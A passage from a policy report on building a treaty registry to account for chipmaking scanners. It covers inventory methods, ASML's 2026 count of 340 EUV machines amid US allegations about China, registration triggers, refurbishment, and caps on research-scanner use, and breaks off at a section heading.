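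By the same calculation, about 81 scanners would be in the factory part of ASML's account if final assembly and testing took 90 days, which is only a guess. The whole industry would have more machines in factories and in transit, because Canon, Nikon and Chinese firms also ship machines, and owners sometimes move scanners between their own sites.

These are averages, and the actual number in transit will vary. If deliveries were independent, the standard deviation would be about √27, or five, so any number between 17 and 37 would be unremarkable. Deliveries that bunch at the end of a quarter would make the number vary more. The registry therefore cannot use Little's law to detect one missing machine, and still has to track each serial number.

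The law is better at revealing a slow build-up. It can be rearranged to give the average stay, which equals the number of items present divided by the rate of arrival. If the transit account held 60 scanners for most of a year while sales stayed at 327 a year, the average trip would have grown to 67 days. Shipping might have slowed, but owners might also be listing machines as "in transit" when they are not being shipped.

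The estimate is less useful for demonstration systems and research scanners, because they can stay for years and are so few that one unusual purchase changes the average. A vendor's or laboratory's past holdings are a better guide for these machines.

### Building the first inventory from existing records

A ledger also needs an opening balance. Companies and governments already hold most of the information, but they collected it for other purposes, and each type of record has gaps.

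| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's shipping and service records | Serial number, model, first buyer, delivery address and repairs | Later sales that did not involve the vendor |
| Export licenses | Which machines a government allowed a company to send, and to whom | Shipments that needed no license, and licenses that nobody used |
| Customs entries | When goods crossed a border, with their declared weight and value | Domestic deliveries, and the link between many crates and one machine |
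| Company accounts | Who owns a machine and what it cost | Borrowed machines, and old ones that still run after the owner has written off their value |

The vendors' records are the best place to start the inventory, because so few companies make scanners. For EUV machines, a single company should be able to list every unit it has ever built. Uranium inspectors have no such list, since anyone with a mine can produce more.

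Export licenses cover only some deliveries. The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that equipment, components and technology need a license if they explicitly fall under its control lists (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). The Netherlands tightened its controls on ASML's second-most-advanced machines, a group of DUV models, only in September 2023, so many earlier deliveries may have no license on file. A delivery from Veldhoven to a fab in Ireland or Germany leaves no ordinary export entry at customs because it stays inside the European Union.

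Old DUV machines will be the hardest to account for. Some may have had several owners, and the vendor may know only the first. The current owner may have bought the machine from a dealer with incomplete papers. Unless the registry exempts such models, it would need both vendors to list what they built and owners to list what they hold.

Each machine should ideally appear in at least two lists kept by different organizations, so that the registry can match them by serial number and investigate any machine that appears on only one. The registry can also estimate how many machines are missing from both lists. If one list has n₁ machines, the other has n₂ and m appear on both, the true total is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m. Suppose the vendor's records show 300 machines, customs entries show 250, and 240 are in both. The estimate is 312 or 313, while the two lists together contain 310, so two or three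 machines are probably missing from both. This method works for clerical gaps but not for smuggling, because it assumes that the lists miss machines independently, and a smuggler would try to keep a machine off both.

All owners should report their holdings for the same date, as countries do under INFCIRC/153. They should also report where each machine was in the preceding years, because an owner who expects a count can move equipment out of reach beforehand, as the Soviet Union did with its tanks. Machines that the registry can't match should go on a separate list of open cases, each with a deadline. Adjusting the opening figure until everything agreed would leave the error in the books permanently.

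Finally, inspectors would have to check the list against the machines. INFCIRC/153 allows inspections to verify the initial report, but at this stage it gives inspectors access only to places where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. Under a similar rule for scanners, an owner could avoid a visit by declaring nothing. A scanner registry could partly close this gap by letting inspectors visit any address in the vendor's delivery and service records, whether or not the current occupant has declared a machine.

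### The 2026 dispute over ASML's count

ASML had to produce something like a first inventory in 2026, when the US government suggested that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML has never been able to export EUV machines to China, and pressure from the first Trump administration led to a block on sales in 2019.

On June 19, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that senior American officials, speaking anonymously, also said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, and cited exports of EUV-related equipment. The officials refused Bloomberg's requests for evidence because the information was sensitive.

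ASML denied both claims the same day. It said it had never sent China an EUV machine, or any part or equipment "specially designed to be used in" one. It also argued that an EUV machine is so large, and needs such constant servicing, that nobody could move one unnoticed, let alone run it.

"EUV-related equipment" is a broader category than the denial covers. A frame or container made for transporting an EUV machine is related to EUV, but it is not used in the machine. A part that fits both EUV and DUV models is also related to EUV, but it was not designed specially for it. Both sides could therefore be describing the same shipments truthfully. Without a list of the parts and transport equipment it covers, a registry would immediately have the same problem.

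ASML also gave American officials an account of its machines. A document that reached the press listed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 decommissioned, with none in mainland China, according to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 驱动之家. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that the company told the officials it knew the exact location of all 340. The company also said that only ASML can transport the machines, that it monitors them online, and that its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs.

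This is the right kind of answer to the allegation, because it is very hard to show directly that a country of China's size does not contain a certain machine. But if ASML is the only maker and every machine it has built is somewhere else, none can be in China. The argument works only if the list is complete and each location is correct. So far the public has seen totals, and no outside body has reported checking the machines counted in them.

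There is even less public evidence for the American claim. People briefed on it told The Economist it was "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that anyone had shipped a whole machine to China, but some believed related components could have got there through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected that the real issue was ASML's DUV trade with China, most of which is legal. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, defended his country's export controls in Washington in late June, and said on July 2 that the government was not then investigating the allegation.

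Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) noted in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that no supporting evidence was public by late July. None appears to have come out since. They point out that China might have obtained a full scanner, major subsystems or only components. They think the hardware could help Chinese engineers learn how particular parts work, but would not give them the experience, suppliers and maintenance skills they need to build and run competitive machines.

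A count of scanners can test only the claim about a whole machine. If ASML's list had no omissions and inspectors found all 340 scanners at their listed locations, they would have ruled out a complete ASML machine in China, but they would have learned little about loose modules. The list also does not cover machines built by others, such as the Chinese EUV prototype, which former ASML engineers reportedly helped build by reverse-engineering older machines.

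The dispute has since become part of a wider argument about exports. A US bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment and would stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. In late November, its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress was due to take up in December, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026). Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far".

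As a side effect, the bill could make vendor records less useful to any future registry. Service visits are one of the main ways a vendor learns where its older machines are and whether they still run. China has hundreds of ASML's DUV machines, and if the company's engineers stopped visiting them, its records would gradually go out of date.

In an interview that 驱动之家 reported on December 2, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said again that the company knows where each EUV machine is and how it is running.

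### Where the other machines fit in ASML's figures

The categories "in operation" and "decommissioned" don't match the accounts that a registry would need, though they may be enough to answer a question about China. If the 340 machines are all those ASML has ever produced, as The Economist's account suggests, then every machine must be either operating or decommissioned, which is almost impossible if taken literally. At 48 sales a year and 30 days in transit, about four EUV machines are being shipped at any moment. If installation takes another three months on average, a further 12 are at customers' sites but not yet running. ASML must have either counted such machines as operating or left them out.

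| Machine | Likely place in ASML's figures | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| In assembly or testing at the factory | Probably left out | Whether a machine counts as "produced" before it leaves |
| Demonstration system | In operation, if it is on the list | Whether the list covers machines that ASML still owns |
| Research scanner | In operation | How many of the 314 do research and how many make chips for sale |
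| In crates or being installed | In operation, or left out | Which date adds a machine to the list |
| Taken apart for parts | Decommissioned | Where the modules went |

The second column is informed guesswork, because ASML has not published definitions. The guess about research scanners is the safest, since they are installed machines that customers use. They may also be the most awkward case for a treaty, because the figure of 314 would not change if a laboratory switched its scanners to production.

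The 26 decommissioned machines make up almost 8% of the EUV total, while only about 5% of all the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are out of use. The EUV share is higher even though the technology is newer, probably because most of the 26 are early development models that customers had little reason to keep once better ones became available.

"Exact location" is also harder to define for these machines. One might stand complete in a warehouse or a museum, but ASML reuses most of the parts that customers return, so the light source of a decommissioned scanner could now be in one country and its wafer stage in another. A registry would have to record what happened to each machine's main modules, especially as the Chinese prototype's builders reportedly studied older machines.

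### Comparing 340 with ASML's sales

ASML's annual reports offer an independent check on the total. They give EUV sales of 18 machines in 2018, 26 in 2019, 31 in 2020, 42 in 2021, 40 in 2022, 53 in 2023, 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, which add up to 302. ASML probably sold about 30 before 2018, so it had sold roughly 330 by the end of 2025.

This is close to 340, but how well the figures agree depends on the date of ASML's count. If the count stopped at the end of 2025, the list has about ten more machines than the sales figures, which a few demonstration systems could easily explain. If it ran to June 2026, ASML would have sold another 20 to 24 machines at the 2025 rate, bringing cumulative sales above 350 and leaving the list more than ten machines short. Part of that gap could be an error in the estimate, since the figure for the early years is rough.

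Even with exact figures for every year, the two totals could differ for legitimate reasons. Demonstration systems and ASML's own test machines count as produced but may never be sold, which makes the list longer than the sales record. Fast shipments have a similar effect because ASML may not record the sale until the following year.

ASML's sales figures can overstate the number of machines because they include used systems. One scanner that the company bought back, refurbished and resold would count as two sales. It is also unclear whether ASML includes the earliest tools, such as the demonstration tool in Albany, among the 340.

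A registry could resolve these questions by asking ASML for each machine's serial number and the dates on which ASML finished building it, shipped it and recorded its sale. The registry could then recalculate the total for any day and match each sale to a machine. Any machine without a recorded sale should be a demonstration system, a test machine or one still on its way to a buyer, and ASML would have to show which.

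## Accounting for machines at the vendor's factory and demonstration sites

Asking ASML when it finished building each machine works only if everyone agrees on what "finished" means. A scanner starts as a set of modules in several countries, and it may have printed thousands of wafers by the time a customer formally accepts it. The registry therefore needs a registration trigger, an event that obliges the vendor to open an entry for a new machine. The registry has no record of the machine before that event, so a later trigger gives a dishonest vendor more time to hide it.

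### How ASML builds and tests a machine

ASML relies on outside suppliers for most parts and modules, and has eight factories of its own in Europe, the United States and Asia. After final assembly in Veldhoven, most new machines go straight to the customer, according to ASML's *Tax Report 2025*. Records from that one campus could therefore cover most of the factory accounting. But the company expects changes in how it makes and assembles its systems around the world, so a treaty should tie the trigger to an event, wherever it happens.

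Most machines go through a factory acceptance test, according to the note on recording sales in ASML's *Annual Report 2023*. Engineers recreate the conditions at the customer's site in a cleanroom and check the machine against its standard specification and any extra terms in the contract. The machine ships only after the customer has waived any requirements it does not meet and signed off. Engineers then partly dismantle it for shipping, install it at the customer's site and test it again in a site acceptance test. ASML says it has never failed to complete an installation, so it records sales of established models on delivery, before the second test.

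### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | What exists by then | What a vendor could hide until then | Who else could confirm the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main frame gets a serial number | A frame, perhaps with a few modules attached | Loose modules | The maker of the frame |
| Optics installed | Most of a scanner | A nearly complete machine that lacks optics | The maker of the optics |
| First light | A machine that can probably print | A complete machine that nobody has switched on | The maker of the light source, from its pulse counter |
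| Factory acceptance test passed | A machine that meets the customer's specification | A working scanner | The customer |

The acceptance test is attractive because two companies sign a document on a known date. But a machine has to work before it can pass, and engineers may run it for weeks beforehand. A prototype might never undergo the test because it has no customer.

First light would be the first time light from the source passes through the optics to the wafer stage. This trigger would cover every machine that has printed anything, but a vendor could avoid it by shipping a complete machine without switching it on and starting it somewhere else. The vendor's engineers might not need to be there, since ASML notes that a customer or another company could be capable of installing a machine. First light can also happen away from the factory for innocent reasons. For example, ASML shipped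 early EUV light sources from San Diego and the rest of the machine from Veldhoven, and the two parts were joined at the customer's site.

Installing the optics is a better event to watch, because no scanner can print without them and the registry could compare ASML's records with deliveries from its optics supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT. The weakness is again that someone could fit the optics after the rest of the machine has left the factory.

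The best trigger is therefore the earliest, the serial number on the main frame. Before that point, a vendor could hide only loose modules, which need their own account anyway. Vendors can number their machines whenever they like, so the treaty would have to fix the moment, for example the day the vendor attaches the first module to the frame. The entry would then gain a date for each of the other three events. These dates would also help to enforce the trigger. If Zeiss has delivered a set of optics that is neither in a registered frame nor in the vendor's stock, there may be an unregistered frame.

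With an early trigger, the registry would count some frames that never become scanners, and the vendor would have to account for each one it scrapped. The registry would also learn how many machines the vendor planned to finish in the coming months, which competitors and investors would like to know. But there would be no ceiling on the number of machines in assembly, so counting them early would not restrict production, and the registry could keep the monthly figures confidential. When engineers install a set of optics, it should be removed from the account for spare modules the same day to avoid double counting.

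### Why fast shipment rules out the factory test

A fast shipment skips some of the factory tests (eeNews Europe, *ASML sees fast shipments of chip equipment hit results*). This can save up to a month, according to Optics & Photonics News' *ASML Books Strong Q2 Gains and Record Orders*, and the final tests take place at the customer's site once the machine is installed and running. ASML records the sale only after the customer accepts the machine.

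The practice became common during the chip shortage of 2022. That July, ASML forecast third-quarter sales of €5.1–5.4 billion, according to the call transcript in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. The forecast left out about €1.1 billion, equal to about a fifth of the quarter's sales, because ASML expected to have more fast shipments awaiting acceptance at the end of the quarter than at the start.

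If the registry opened an entry only when a machine passed its factory test, all these machines would have left the factory, crossed borders and started printing without an entry. Even if passing the site test could also open an entry, each machine would be recorded only at the end of installation. At the rate used earlier, a customer that ran a standard EUV machine for 30 days before accepting it could do the exposures for about 7,800 wafers.

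New models would appear especially late, because ASML waits for the site test before recording a sale until a new type has a record of successful acceptance. ASML shipped its first High-NA EXE:5200B in April 2025 and demonstrated the machine's full specification at a customer's site that year. It also brought standard NXE:3800E machines up to full specification after they were already in customers' fabs, so a machine can be useful before it does everything the vendor promised.

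ASML has a financial reason to get machines accepted quickly, since it cannot record the sale until then. A state-owned vendor such as Aishengna may not be under the same pressure, and could leave a machine formally unaccepted for years while the customer used it. This would not matter much if the frame triggered registration, because a fast-shipped machine would already have an entry when it left the factory. The date of final acceptance would only need to be added to that entry.

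### Prototypes, demonstration systems and training machines

Vendors also keep some of the scanners they build. According to its *Annual Report 2013*, ASML had prototypes, evaluation systems and training systems similar to the machines it sells. It also leased some machines to customers. A leased machine belongs to the vendor but stands at the customer's site, so the registry should name the customer as its custodian.

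ASML's head of media relations, Monique Mols, said at the press conference transcribed in AllMind's *Q4 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call* that the company has several training centers around the world. ASML opened a new one in Phoenix in 2025. A training center may have a complete scanner or only the modules that trainees practice on, so the vendor should list both. Machines that the vendor runs with a partner, such as those in the joint ASML–imec laboratory, belong with the research scanners.

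ASML's accounts give a rough idea of how often machines change status. Accountants treat a machine for sale as inventory and a machine the company uses itself as a fixed asset. When ASML decides to keep a machine, it moves the machine's value from inventory to fixed assets. If it later decides to sell the machine, it moves the value back. Neither transfer involves cash, so neither appears in the cash flow statement.

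In 2012 ASML moved €204.8 million from inventory to fixed assets and €222.9 million in the other direction. In 2013 it moved €115.9 million into fixed assets and €48.2 million into inventory. From 2009 to 2013, transfers into fixed assets totaled almost €1 billion.

These sums give a very rough count of machines. ASML's average selling price in 2012 was €22.4 million and its gross margin was 42.4%, so a typical machine cost about €13 million to make. If the transfers were all typical machines, ASML took about 16 for its own use or for leasing that year, when it sold 170. The same calculation gives about eight for 2013. The real numbers could be lower, because prototypes of new models tend to cost more.

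Machines therefore changed status routinely, in both directions. A registry that recorded a machine's status only once, when the vendor built it, would soon be out of date. The accounts also show that ASML already has a rule for moving a machine back to inventory, which applies once the company no longer holds the machine for use and intends to sell it. The registry could require an entry on the date of that move, and auditors could compare the entry with ASML's accounts.

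The registry would need the company's internal list of fixed assets, with a serial number for each machine, as well as its published accounts. The accounts give values in euros but don't list serial numbers, and they have become less detailed about transfers between fixed assets and inventory. The 2023 report has a single line for the net movement. In 2012, transfers came to nearly €430 million, but a net figure would have been about €18 million.

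### Moving a machine from one status to another

The factory account should have one part for assembly and refurbishment and another for demonstration systems, since only demonstration systems have a ceiling. Prototypes and training machines would count as demonstration systems. The table gives a possible procedure for each change.

| Change | What the vendor files first | What closes the old entry |
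|---|---|---|
| Assembly to demonstration | The serial number, purpose and new location, with proof that the ceiling has room | A matching entry in the vendor's list of fixed assets, and a check of the number plate at the new location |
| Demonstration to sale | Advance notice with the buyer's name and address, and a final reading of the usage counters | A signed receipt from the next custodian, for the same serial number |
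| Return for refurbishment | The previous owner's name and the machine's last recorded list of main modules | The vendor's confirmation of receipt, after checking the modules against the list |
| Refurbishment to resale | A new list of main modules, showing where each replaced one went | A signed receipt from the next custodian, for the original serial number |

A vendor that has reached its ceiling has a reason not to file the first of these changes. It could leave a working machine in the assembly account and show it to customers anyway. The registry could prevent this with a time limit that starts at first light. For example, if the vendor normally ships a machine 60 days after first light, a machine that hadn't shipped after 120 days would automatically count as a demonstration system.

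The limit would need exceptions. In 2023 some of ASML's customers asked for later delivery because their factories were not ready, and ASML was able to offer the machines to others. A vendor in this position could ask for an extension and attach a letter from the customer. The buyer can change late in the process, which is also a reason to track machines by serial number rather than by order.

A demonstration system may need refurbishment before it is sold, and ASML includes this expense in the cost of the sale. The machine should move to the assembly and refurbishment part of the account while the work lasts. Some machines are sold without being moved, for example when a customer buys one it has been leasing. There would be no crates or customs papers to check, so both companies should sign the change and an inspector should read the serial number on site.

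### Refurbished machines

ASML sold 27 used systems in 2025, about 8% of the 327 scanners it sold that year. It has no standing commitment to buy machines back, but sometimes buys one when another customer wants it. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023) puts the usual number of refurbishments at around 30 a year, at sites in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. The vendor's account therefore has to cover these refurbishment sites as well as the main factory.

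By late 2023, ASML had refurbished only DUV machines, and 20 to 25 of the 30 it refurbished in a typical year were from its older PAS family. If a registry exempted PAS machines, it would need to track only five to ten refurbishments a year. ASML will probably eventually refurbish EUV machines too, since it designed them for easy refurbishment.

ASML lists a machine it has bought back as work in process during refurbishment and as a finished product afterwards. According to the 2013 report, the machine remains listed as a finished product until ASML sells it. New machines go under the same two headings, so an outsider who saw only the totals could not tell refurbished machines from new ones.

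The harder problem is deciding whether a rebuilt machine is still the same machine. ASML may recondition a whole scanner or only some of its parts, and it also buys outdated models to reuse their modules in newer ones. A simple rule would tie a machine's identity to its main frame, as a car's is tied to its chassis. The vendor could then replace every other module without changing the serial number. If it replaced the frame, it would register a new machine, link the two entries and keep the old entry open until inspectors certified that the old frame had been destroyed.

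The registry should record a machine's model name and performance as separate details that can be updated. ASML sells upgrades that turn older machines into improved models at the customer's fab. An upgraded machine keeps its serial number but may be able to print more wafers than its registry entry shows.

Serial numbers also have to carry over correctly when the vendor changes software. ASML is moving to a new enterprise resource planning system, the software a large company uses to track its orders, stock and accounts. The registry should obtain full machine lists from before and after any such move and compare them line by line.

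### What usage logs would reveal

Demonstration machines can print real patterns. In 2006 ASML shipped two early EUV machines, which it called alpha demo tools, to research centers. It had already used one of them to print test images with 35-nanometer features, according to ASML (2006). Machines that have not yet reached mass production can also process many wafers. By the end of 2025, customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines.

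A usage log would help the registry tell a demonstration from production. The simplest measure is the number of light pulses. ASML already offers a maintenance service for light sources that it bills monthly by the number of pulses from each source, so it trusts the counters enough to base invoices on them.

A standard EUV machine that fires 50,000 pulses a second and processes 220 wafers an hour uses about 820,000 pulses for each pass of a wafer, if its source fires continuously. Suppose a vendor reports 500 passes in a month of demonstrations, but the pulse counter has gone up by 40 billion. That is about nine days of nonstop firing, enough for roughly 49,000 passes, and the vendor would have to explain the difference.

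A high count could have an innocent explanation, because engineers also run the light source for tests without wafers. A low count is more informative, since a machine whose source has barely fired cannot have made many chips. But the source can be replaced, and a new one may come with its counter at zero. The log should therefore include the source's serial number and a counter reading each time someone replaces it.

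Mask records would help show whether a machine is making products. A machine that prints with the same few masks thousands of times probably is, while one that switches among many test patterns probably isn't. The registry would need only an identifier for each mask and the number of times the machine used it, not the pattern itself. It could also ask where the exposed wafers went, because a demonstration site without etching and deposition tools has to send them elsewhere to be made into chips.

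ASML's software monitors how machines perform in customers' fabs and can spot low productivity, according to ASML's *Customer support*. In a fab, the vendor's data provide a partial check on the customer. At a demonstration site, however, the vendor runs the machine and controls the software that produces the log, so the registry should give these logs less weight unless it can compare them with a counter that the vendor does not control.

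### Likely failures and the signs they leave

The easiest way to hide a machine's use is probably to keep it listed as unfinished. The vendor has registered it, so nothing is missing from the ledger, but the machine stays in the assembly account while engineers use it for something else. If the factory normally holds about 81 machines for 90 days each, holding back five more would raise the average time in the account, calculated with Little's law, to only 96 days. A list of machines by time in the account would show the problem much sooner, because these five would have been there far longer than the rest. Their entries might also have a date for first light and a rising pulse count, but no date for a factory test or shipment.

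A vendor might instead sell a demonstration system without filing an entry. If the buyer reports the machine, the ledger will have a receipt with no matching dispatch. If neither reports it, the evidence will be in other records. The machine disappears from the vendor's list of fixed assets, and the company's sales include one more scanner than the registry shows. Spare parts and service engineers may start going to an address with no registered machine. The next physical inventory should also be one machine short, unless the vendor moves the old number plate to another scanner. To detect that, inspectors would also have to check the serial numbers of the main modules.

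The last failure occurs when the vendor takes back an old scanner, refurbishes it and registers it as new. This could be an honest mistake, especially if the vendor replaced most of the modules. The ledger then shows one machine too many, and the old serial number stays in the refurbishment account with no matching machine. The new entry may also list modules already listed under the old serial number. Deliveries of optics are another check. If an EUV vendor registered 50 new machines in a year but took only 48 new sets of optics from its supplier and its stock, two of the machines probably contain old optics.

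A more serious case would be the reverse, in which a vendor puts the serial number of a worn-out scanner on a new machine and secretly scraps the old one so that the total never rises. The vendor would then have used more new sets of optics than the new machines and repairs it had recorded could explain. The machine's history would also look odd, with an old serial number, a full set of new modules and perhaps a sudden jump in output.

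## Accounting for scanners at research centers

One company is responsible for every machine in a vendor's factory, but at a research center one organization may own a scanner, another may run it, and competing chipmakers may take turns using it. The registry needs a rule for which of them reports the scanner and a way to tell whether it is still used for research.

### Where the research scanners are

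Few High-NA EUV scanners, the newest type, exist so far. *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) counted ten running with four customers in September 2026, plus three in shipment or installation. Chipmakers hold most of them. According to *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025), the first five were all the R&D model EXE:5000, and Intel received two, TSMC one and Samsung one. The fifth went to a laboratory in Veldhoven that ASML runs jointly with imec, a Belgian research center for chip technology. By July 2025, ASML had shipped six High-NA systems but recorded revenue for only three, so a registry that relied on sales figures would have missed half of them.

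The Veldhoven laboratory opened in June 2024. According to ASML (2024), it is meant to let chipmakers and their suppliers work on the first High-NA prototype while they wait for their own machines. In March 2026 imec received a newer model, the EXE:5200, at its cleanroom in Leuven, which already had standard EUV scanners. Imec expected to finish qualifying the machine (testing that it is ready for regular use) by the fourth quarter, according to an announcement republished by Silicon Saxony (2026), a German industry association.

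In the United States, the main public site is the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State. NY Creates, the non-profit that runs the complex, lists a standard EUV scanner there and a High-NA EXE:5200B to come in its *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Center*. It expected to switch on the new machine's light before the end of 2026. *Schumer Celebrates Arrival of Cutting-Edge Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography (EUV) Chip-Making Technology Components*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, reports that the first major components have arrived. As of early December, there seemed to be no public report that imec's machine had qualified or that Albany's had produced light.

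Japan plans a similar center in Chitose, Hokkaido. A national research institute, AIST, would run it and start operations in fiscal year 2029, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2025). The expected users include universities, equipment makers and Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker with a plant in the same city. China's EUV prototype would also belong in the research account if China joined the agreement.

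### Who answers for a shared scanner

The Veldhoven laboratory is a hard case for the rule that every machine has one custodian. ASML and imec both operate it. The host is presumably ASML, whose headquarters are in the town. imec's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing* lists three groups of users: chipmakers working on private projects, suppliers of materials and equipment, and imec's own research program with its partners. The partners' announcements do not name the scanner's owner, but an auditor could probably find out by checking whether the scanner is on ASML's list of fixed assets.

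The treaty should say who reports a shared scanner, because otherwise both partners might list it, or each might assume that the other had. The host should be the custodian and do the reporting, because it controls the building and can stop anyone from removing the machine. In Veldhoven, ASML would report the scanner's arrival, main modules, monthly use and departure. Imec should countersign the usage figures, since ASML also built the machine and supplies the software that records what it does. Users would not report to the registry, but the host would have to record who used the scanner and when.

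As with nuclear material, a government would pass these reports on. The Netherlands would do so for Veldhoven, and the scanner would count toward the Dutch ceiling on research scanners. This rule is easy to apply, but a country that hosts a shared laboratory would use part of its own allowance on other countries' research. Each government might then prefer to buy its own machine, which would leave inspectors with more scanners to watch. The treaty could avoid this by letting partner countries lend some of their allowance to the host.

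Imec's new scanner in Leuven is part of a pilot line called NanoIC. The European Union and six European states jointly fund the line's equipment and operation, according to imec's *High NA EUV lithography*. Depending on their contracts, the funders may have a say in any sale, but they cannot show an inspector the machine. The registry should therefore name imec as the custodian and list the funders only as parties to notify before a transfer.

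Ownership, custody, location and use can each change without the others, so they need separate entries:

- **New owner, same host.** The owner's name changes in the record, and the machine stays in the research account.
- **New host or operator.** The old and new custodians both sign, and an inspector reads the serial number on site.
- **New location.** The machine goes through the transit account like any other shipment.
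- **New use.** The machine changes accounts, even if it stays where it is.

The Veldhoven prototype may soon need one of these entries. Imec planned to keep the laboratory open while its own machine went through qualification, but neither Imec nor ASML seems to have announced what will happen to the prototype afterwards. ASML could sell it to a chipmaker, take it apart for study and parts, or keep it as a demonstration system if that would not put ASML over its ceiling.

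### Whether research scanners could make enough chips to matter

One argument for ignoring research scanners is that they are too few and too slow to matter. ASML's published ratings make it possible to test this. The company's chief executive put the output of the EXE:5200B at more than 175 wafers an hour, 60% above the EXE:5000, according to All About Industries' *With ASML's New EXE Generation, High-NA EUVL is Ready for Practical Use*. If a scanner worked at 175 wafers an hour for half the year, the total would be:

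175 × 24 × 365 × 0.5 = 766,500 exposures a year

An exposure here means one pass of one wafer through the machine. If each wafer needs 20 exposures, the scanner could do the exposures for about 38,000 wafers a year. Each wafer has room for roughly 60 AI chips the size of Nvidia's H100 (814 square millimeters). If half of the chips worked, one scanner's wafers would yield more than a million AI chips a year.

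The result depends heavily on how busy the scanner is. High-NA machines were available more than 80% of the time by April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed*, so breakdowns alone would not keep a machine idle for half the year. Actual use has been much lower. Intel, which has at least three High-NA scanners, went from a total of around 30,000 wafers in February 2025 to more than a million in September 2026. If it had three scanners throughout that period, each averaged about 210,000 exposures a year, some of them for production.

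| Use of the scanner | Exposures a year | Wafers a year, at 20 exposures each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time at the rated speed | 1,226,400 | About 61,000 |
| 50% of the time at the rated speed | 766,500 | About 38,000 |
| Intel's recent average | About 210,000 | About 10,500 |

Fabs use scanners much more heavily than this average. In 2022, 51 standard EUV machines each exposed more than 500,000 wafers, according to ASML slides published by EUV Litho (2023). The best of them exposed over 2,900 wafers a day for a week, compared with 2,100 a day in the calculation above. A research center could therefore get close to 766,500 exposures only if it used its scanner as heavily as a fab does.

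Several of the assumptions are generous. The hourly figure is a peak rating, which ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* gives for a dose of 50 millijoules of light per square centimeter. Some fine patterns need a higher dose, so the machine spends longer on each part of the wafer. Engineers also lose time when they change masks or test settings.

High-NA optics also print a smaller area at once. The largest chip that fits in a single exposure is 429 square millimeters, half the usual 858 (Cutress, 2026, *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*). ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* describes faster stages that make up for the smaller field, so the hourly rating presumably allows for the extra exposures. But a chip as large as the H100 would not fit in one field, so the scanner would have to print it in two halves, each with its own mask, and join them accurately. This takes more time and creates more chances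 for defects.

The figure of 20 exposures, by contrast, understates how many wafers the scanner could serve. A chipmaker would normally use High-NA only for the finest layers, where imec has found that one exposure can replace three or four on a standard EUV machine. If a chip needed only five High-NA exposures, the same scanner could serve about 153,000 wafers a year, although other scanners would have to print the remaining layers.

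The most important limit on chip production at a research site is the other equipment it would need. The Veldhoven laboratory has machines that coat, develop and measure wafers, but some of the processing before and after exposure takes place at imec in Leuven, so the laboratory could not secretly make finished chips by itself. The research centers in Leuven and Albany have much more of the necessary equipment, though probably too few etching and deposition tools to keep a scanner busy all year.

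So the argument is fairly good for a laboratory that has little besides a scanner, but not for a research center with a complete line. Even a tenth of the calculated output would be more than 100,000 AI chips a year.

### Keeping research use separate from production

The simplest safeguard is for the custodian to declare that the scanner is for research, which makes using it to produce chips for sale a violation. This gives other countries a legal basis for a complaint but does not help them detect a violation. It also works poorly for a machine used for both research and production. ASML (2026) reports that Intel's million High-NA wafers include equipment tests, research and production, but gives no separate figure for each. The clearest rule for mixed use would be to place a scanner in the production account as soon as it prints any wafer intended for sale.

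A cap on wafer exposures would limit the damage from a false declaration. It should count exposures rather than wafers because the same wafer may pass through the scanner many times. For example, a limit of 100,000 exposures a year for each machine would cap output at 5,000 wafers with 20 exposures each. It would still leave room for work like Intel's early research, which had used around 30,000 wafers about ten months after the company assembled its first High-NA machine. A newly installed scanner would need an extra allowance for its acceptance tests.

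A center could get around a limit on each machine's exposures by saving its High-NA scanner for the finest layers. At five exposures per wafer, 100,000 exposures would be enough for 20,000 wafers. A combined limit on all the EUV scanners at a site would work better, because exposures on the standard machines that print the other layers would count toward the same allowance.

Exposure logs are needed to enforce any such ceiling. They are more trustworthy at a shared laboratory than at a vendor's demonstration site, since more than one organization can keep its own copy. The scanner's wafer count can also be checked against that of the track, the machine that coats wafers before exposure and develops them afterwards. The track in Albany comes from the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, so its count does not depend on ASML. The two counts would differ slightly because engineers sometimes test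 one machine without the other, but anyone who wanted to hide months of production would have to falsify both.

Inspectors could also list the site's other equipment and estimate how many wafers the line could finish in a month, which depends on the slowest step. If the etching tools can handle only 300 finished wafers a month, spare scanner time is less worrying. This check fails if exposed wafers leave to be finished elsewhere, which is an ordinary part of research at Veldhoven and Leuven, on opposite sides of the Dutch–Belgian border. The custodian would therefore have to report how many exposed wafers left the site and where they went.

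These measures work best together. The ceiling should be the main limit, because it applies whatever purpose the custodian declares. The logs and track counts would show whether the site kept to it. The equipment list would mostly help inspectors decide where to spend their time, since a laboratory with only a scanner and a track needs fewer visits than a center that could make whole chips.

### Protecting the secrets of research partners

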